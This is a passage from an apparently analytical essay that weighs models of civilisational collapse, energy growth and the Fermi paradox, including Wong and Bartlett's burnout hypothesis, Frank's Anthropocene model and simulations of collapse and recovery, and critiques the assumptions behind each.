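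Wong and Bartlett apply this reasoning to the whole world because the internet lets people interact as though they lived in one enormous city. Eventually crises may come faster than people can respond, which they call asymptotic burnout. New sources of energy can also make the shocks larger, as fossil fuels did through climate change and nuclear fission through the threat of nuclear winter. The alternative is "homeostatic awakening", in which a civilisation recognises the danger and puts stability and well-being ahead of growth.

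Their examples of partial awakenings include the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the reduction of nuclear arsenals from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. Both show that governments can deal with a particular danger, but neither required an end to growth. World energy use kept rising while the ozone layer began to recover. The examples are at least as consistent with the view that a growing civilisation can manage its problems as with the view that it must choose between burnout and giving up growth.

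Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) object in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* that a pattern among cities need not hold for a civilisation. National governments have powers that cities lack, and societies can learn from others that meet a problem first. They also regard the fall of cities such as Angkor and Babylon as local reorganisation, since successor states took over many of their resources. This means history contains no example of the planetary burnout Wong and Bartlett describe, though the cities' own institutions may not have survived. But societies would find it harder to learn from each other if the world did behave as one city, because they might all meet the same crisis at once.

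The exponent for energy is uncertain too. Wong and Bartlett say that a city's total energy use grows faster than its population, but *A synergetic perspective on urban scaling, urban regulatory focus and their interrelations* lists household electricity among the quantities that grow only in proportion to population. The equation also implies that a growing population should grow by a rising percentage each year, but world population growth has slowed from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to less than 1%. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that there is no evidence yet for their hypothesis.

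### When a civilisation changes its planet

*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models a more familiar danger, in which a population changes its planet's condition by using the planet's resources. Energy helps the population grow, but damage to the planet eventually makes the population shrink. The civilisation can start with an energy source that does a lot of damage and later switch to one that does less.

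The model produced four kinds of outcome. In some runs the population levelled off smoothly. In others it overshot, and a large part of it died before the rest stabilised. Some civilisations collapsed without changing their energy source. Others switched to the less damaging source and seemed to recover, but collapsed anyway because the planet was already changing too fast. Frank told SciTechDaily, in *Could alien civilizations help predict the fate of our planet*, that a switch to solar power could also come too late on Earth.

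Cheap clean energy could make a civilisation much safer in this model, since a lower price would encourage people to switch to it earlier. But if it arrived after the planet had passed a tipping point, it might only let a doomed population grow a little longer. *Triggering a Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"* (2021), a later study using a similar framework, considers whether any civilisation that uses resources intensively would tend to reach such a point.

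These are models of possible behaviour, so the share of runs that end in collapse does not estimate the Earth's chances. The model also leaves out the institutions that decide when to switch. It supports the concern that energy use can damage the conditions a civilisation depends on, but it does not include complexity, so it cannot test whether abundant energy makes society too complex to manage.

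### Simulating collapse and recovery

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, April 2026) simulated the ten 1,000-year scenarios, allowing each civilisation to collapse and recover repeatedly. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year, while its technology improves at a steady rate. It collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses some of its technology and stays inactive for a set number of years before starting again with a fraction of the original stock.

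Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with small random changes to most settings. The table shows six of the ten scenarios. The first collapse dates for Ouroboros and Living with the Land are the starting stock divided by yearly use, because neither scenario has random disasters.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Yearly use | Yearly chance of disaster | Average first collapse | Share of time active |
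|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | Never | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% | None in about two thirds of runs | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 0 | Year 689 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 0 | About year 615 | 87% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 0.1% | Year 223 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 0 | About year 240 | 38% |

Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. The two that never did, Golden Age and Out of Eden, could not have collapsed, because Blanco and colleagues set both their resource use and their chance of disaster to zero. Living with the Land has a low impact on its environment, yet they set it to use up its stock faster than any other society. After its first collapse it spends 100 years inactive, recovers a tenth of its original stock and uses that up in 24 years. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about whether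 a simpler society would last.

Blanco and colleagues also varied one setting at a time. The rate of resource use and the share of the stock recovered after a collapse usually made the biggest difference, but in one scenario, Sword of Damocles, the chance of disaster mattered more. These comparisons partly depend on the ranges tested, because varying a setting more widely can make its effect look larger. Resource use varied 25-fold, from 0.1 to 2.5.

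The model could represent a better energy supply as a larger stock or a slower rate of depletion. Doubling the starting stock in Ouroboros would delay the first collapse from about year 615 to year 1,231, which is after the simulation ends. But if people responded by doubling their yearly use, a complete rebound, the first collapse would again come in about year 615.

The simulation cannot test the claim about complexity, because improving technology changes neither resource use nor the chance of disaster. Losing more technology in a collapse also has almost no effect on the results. Blanco and colleagues say they assumed most of their settings rather than taking them from observations. Their suggestion that societies should store seeds and knowledge to speed up recovery is sensible, but the simulation supports it mainly because they assumed that a better recovery is possible.

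### Whether energy use must keep growing

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a civilisation can stop increasing its energy use. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, argue that moving up the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for a technological civilisation that lasts. They attribute this to a proposed physical law that systems supplied with energy follow the paths that turn it into waste heat fastest. The idea is close to Lotka's and Odum's maximum power principle.

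Their evidence comes from silver particles in alcohol. When they applied a high enough voltage, the particles joined into a chain that conducted electricity. They then connected two identical vials to the same limited supply. In 14 of the 15 runs they list, only one vial kept a working chain, because the first good chain lowered the voltage available to the other. The current reached about 98% of the highest value the circuit allowed.

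The experiment shows how a successful structure can deprive a competing one of energy. It is weak evidence about civilisations, because they can make agreements and change what they want. The researchers could calculate the maximum current because they had built the circuit, but nobody can calculate the highest energy use that a civilisation's circumstances allow. The silver chains sometimes broke, probably because of their own heat, so if the comparison with civilisations holds, it suggests a risk of collapse as well as a tendency to grow.

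Han and colleagues also project energy use forward at its past growth rate of 1.5% a year. On their graph, people use as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun (Type I) by about 2600, and as much as the Sun produces (Type II) by about 4100. In their text, however, they put Type II between 3,000 and 10,000 years after Type I. If the growth took place on Earth, Balbi and Lingam's formula implies 11°C of warming by about 2490. Han and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest moving energy-intensive industries into space.

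Gurovich tested the assumption of exponential growth against world energy data from 1965 to 2024. Kardashev had assumed growth of 1% a year, which fits the data badly. Growth of about 2% a year fits well, but so does a constant rise of 0.24 trillion watts a year. If the 2% growth continued, humanity would reach Type II around the year 3550, whereas the constant rise would take about 1.6 quadrillion years, far longer than the Sun will last.

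The data reject only the 1% rate, although the paper's subtitle claims a "statistical falsification" of exponential growth. Gurovich rules out lasting growth at 2% because of waste heat and limited resources, not because of the data. Another objection to exponential growth is that energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020. This applies equally to the straight line, because both rise every year.

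If the straight line is correct, yearly growth has slowed from more than 4% in 1965 to about 1.2% in 2024. Neither the straight line nor a steady 2% matches the accelerating growth that leads to burnout in Wong and Bartlett's model. Sixty years of data can't show which pattern will continue, let alone that a physical law forces people to use more energy.

### What one civilisation can tell us

Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, point out that the Earth is the only known planet with technology on a global scale. In the survival analysis that Scheffer and colleagues applied to states, our global civilisation would be a single case that has not yet ended. Suppose it has existed for about 200 years and faced the same risk of collapse each year. It would have had a 5% chance of lasting this long if the yearly risk were 1.5%, and an 82% chance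 if the risk were 0.1%. Our survival is evidence against very high risks, but we can't tell from it whether such a civilisation will typically last 1,000 years or a million.

Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can ask the question only while their civilisation survives. World energy use has quadrupled since 1965 without a global collapse, but nuclear weapons, medicine, trade and international institutions also changed over that period. This single case cannot show the effect of energy, because there is no world with the same history but less energy to compare it with.

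The lack of any sign of other civilisations is limited evidence on whether far more energy would make a civilisation safer. If rapidly growing civilisations were common and long-lived, some should have spread widely enough for us to notice, and the puzzle of why we haven't seen any is known as the Fermi paradox. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this counts only against fast growth. Civilisations that grow slowly, or that survive in smaller numbers after a collapse, could exist without our having seen them. Blanco and colleagues add that a civilisation active 38% of the time would be easy to miss, and that two such civilisations would both be active only 14% of the time if their timing were unrelated.

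Life or intelligence may also be so rare that there is nobody nearby to find. We can't tell from the silence whether abundant energy is dangerous, because we don't know how often civilisations arise, how many obtain abundant energy, or how visible they are before and after a collapse.

Finding another civilisation would help answer this question, but the first one found might not be typical. Wong and Bartlett suggest that civilisations close to burnout may be the easiest to detect, because they change their planets so much. If so, astronomers could find several high-energy civilisations close to burnout while missing many others that had used just as much energy safely, or had learned to use less.
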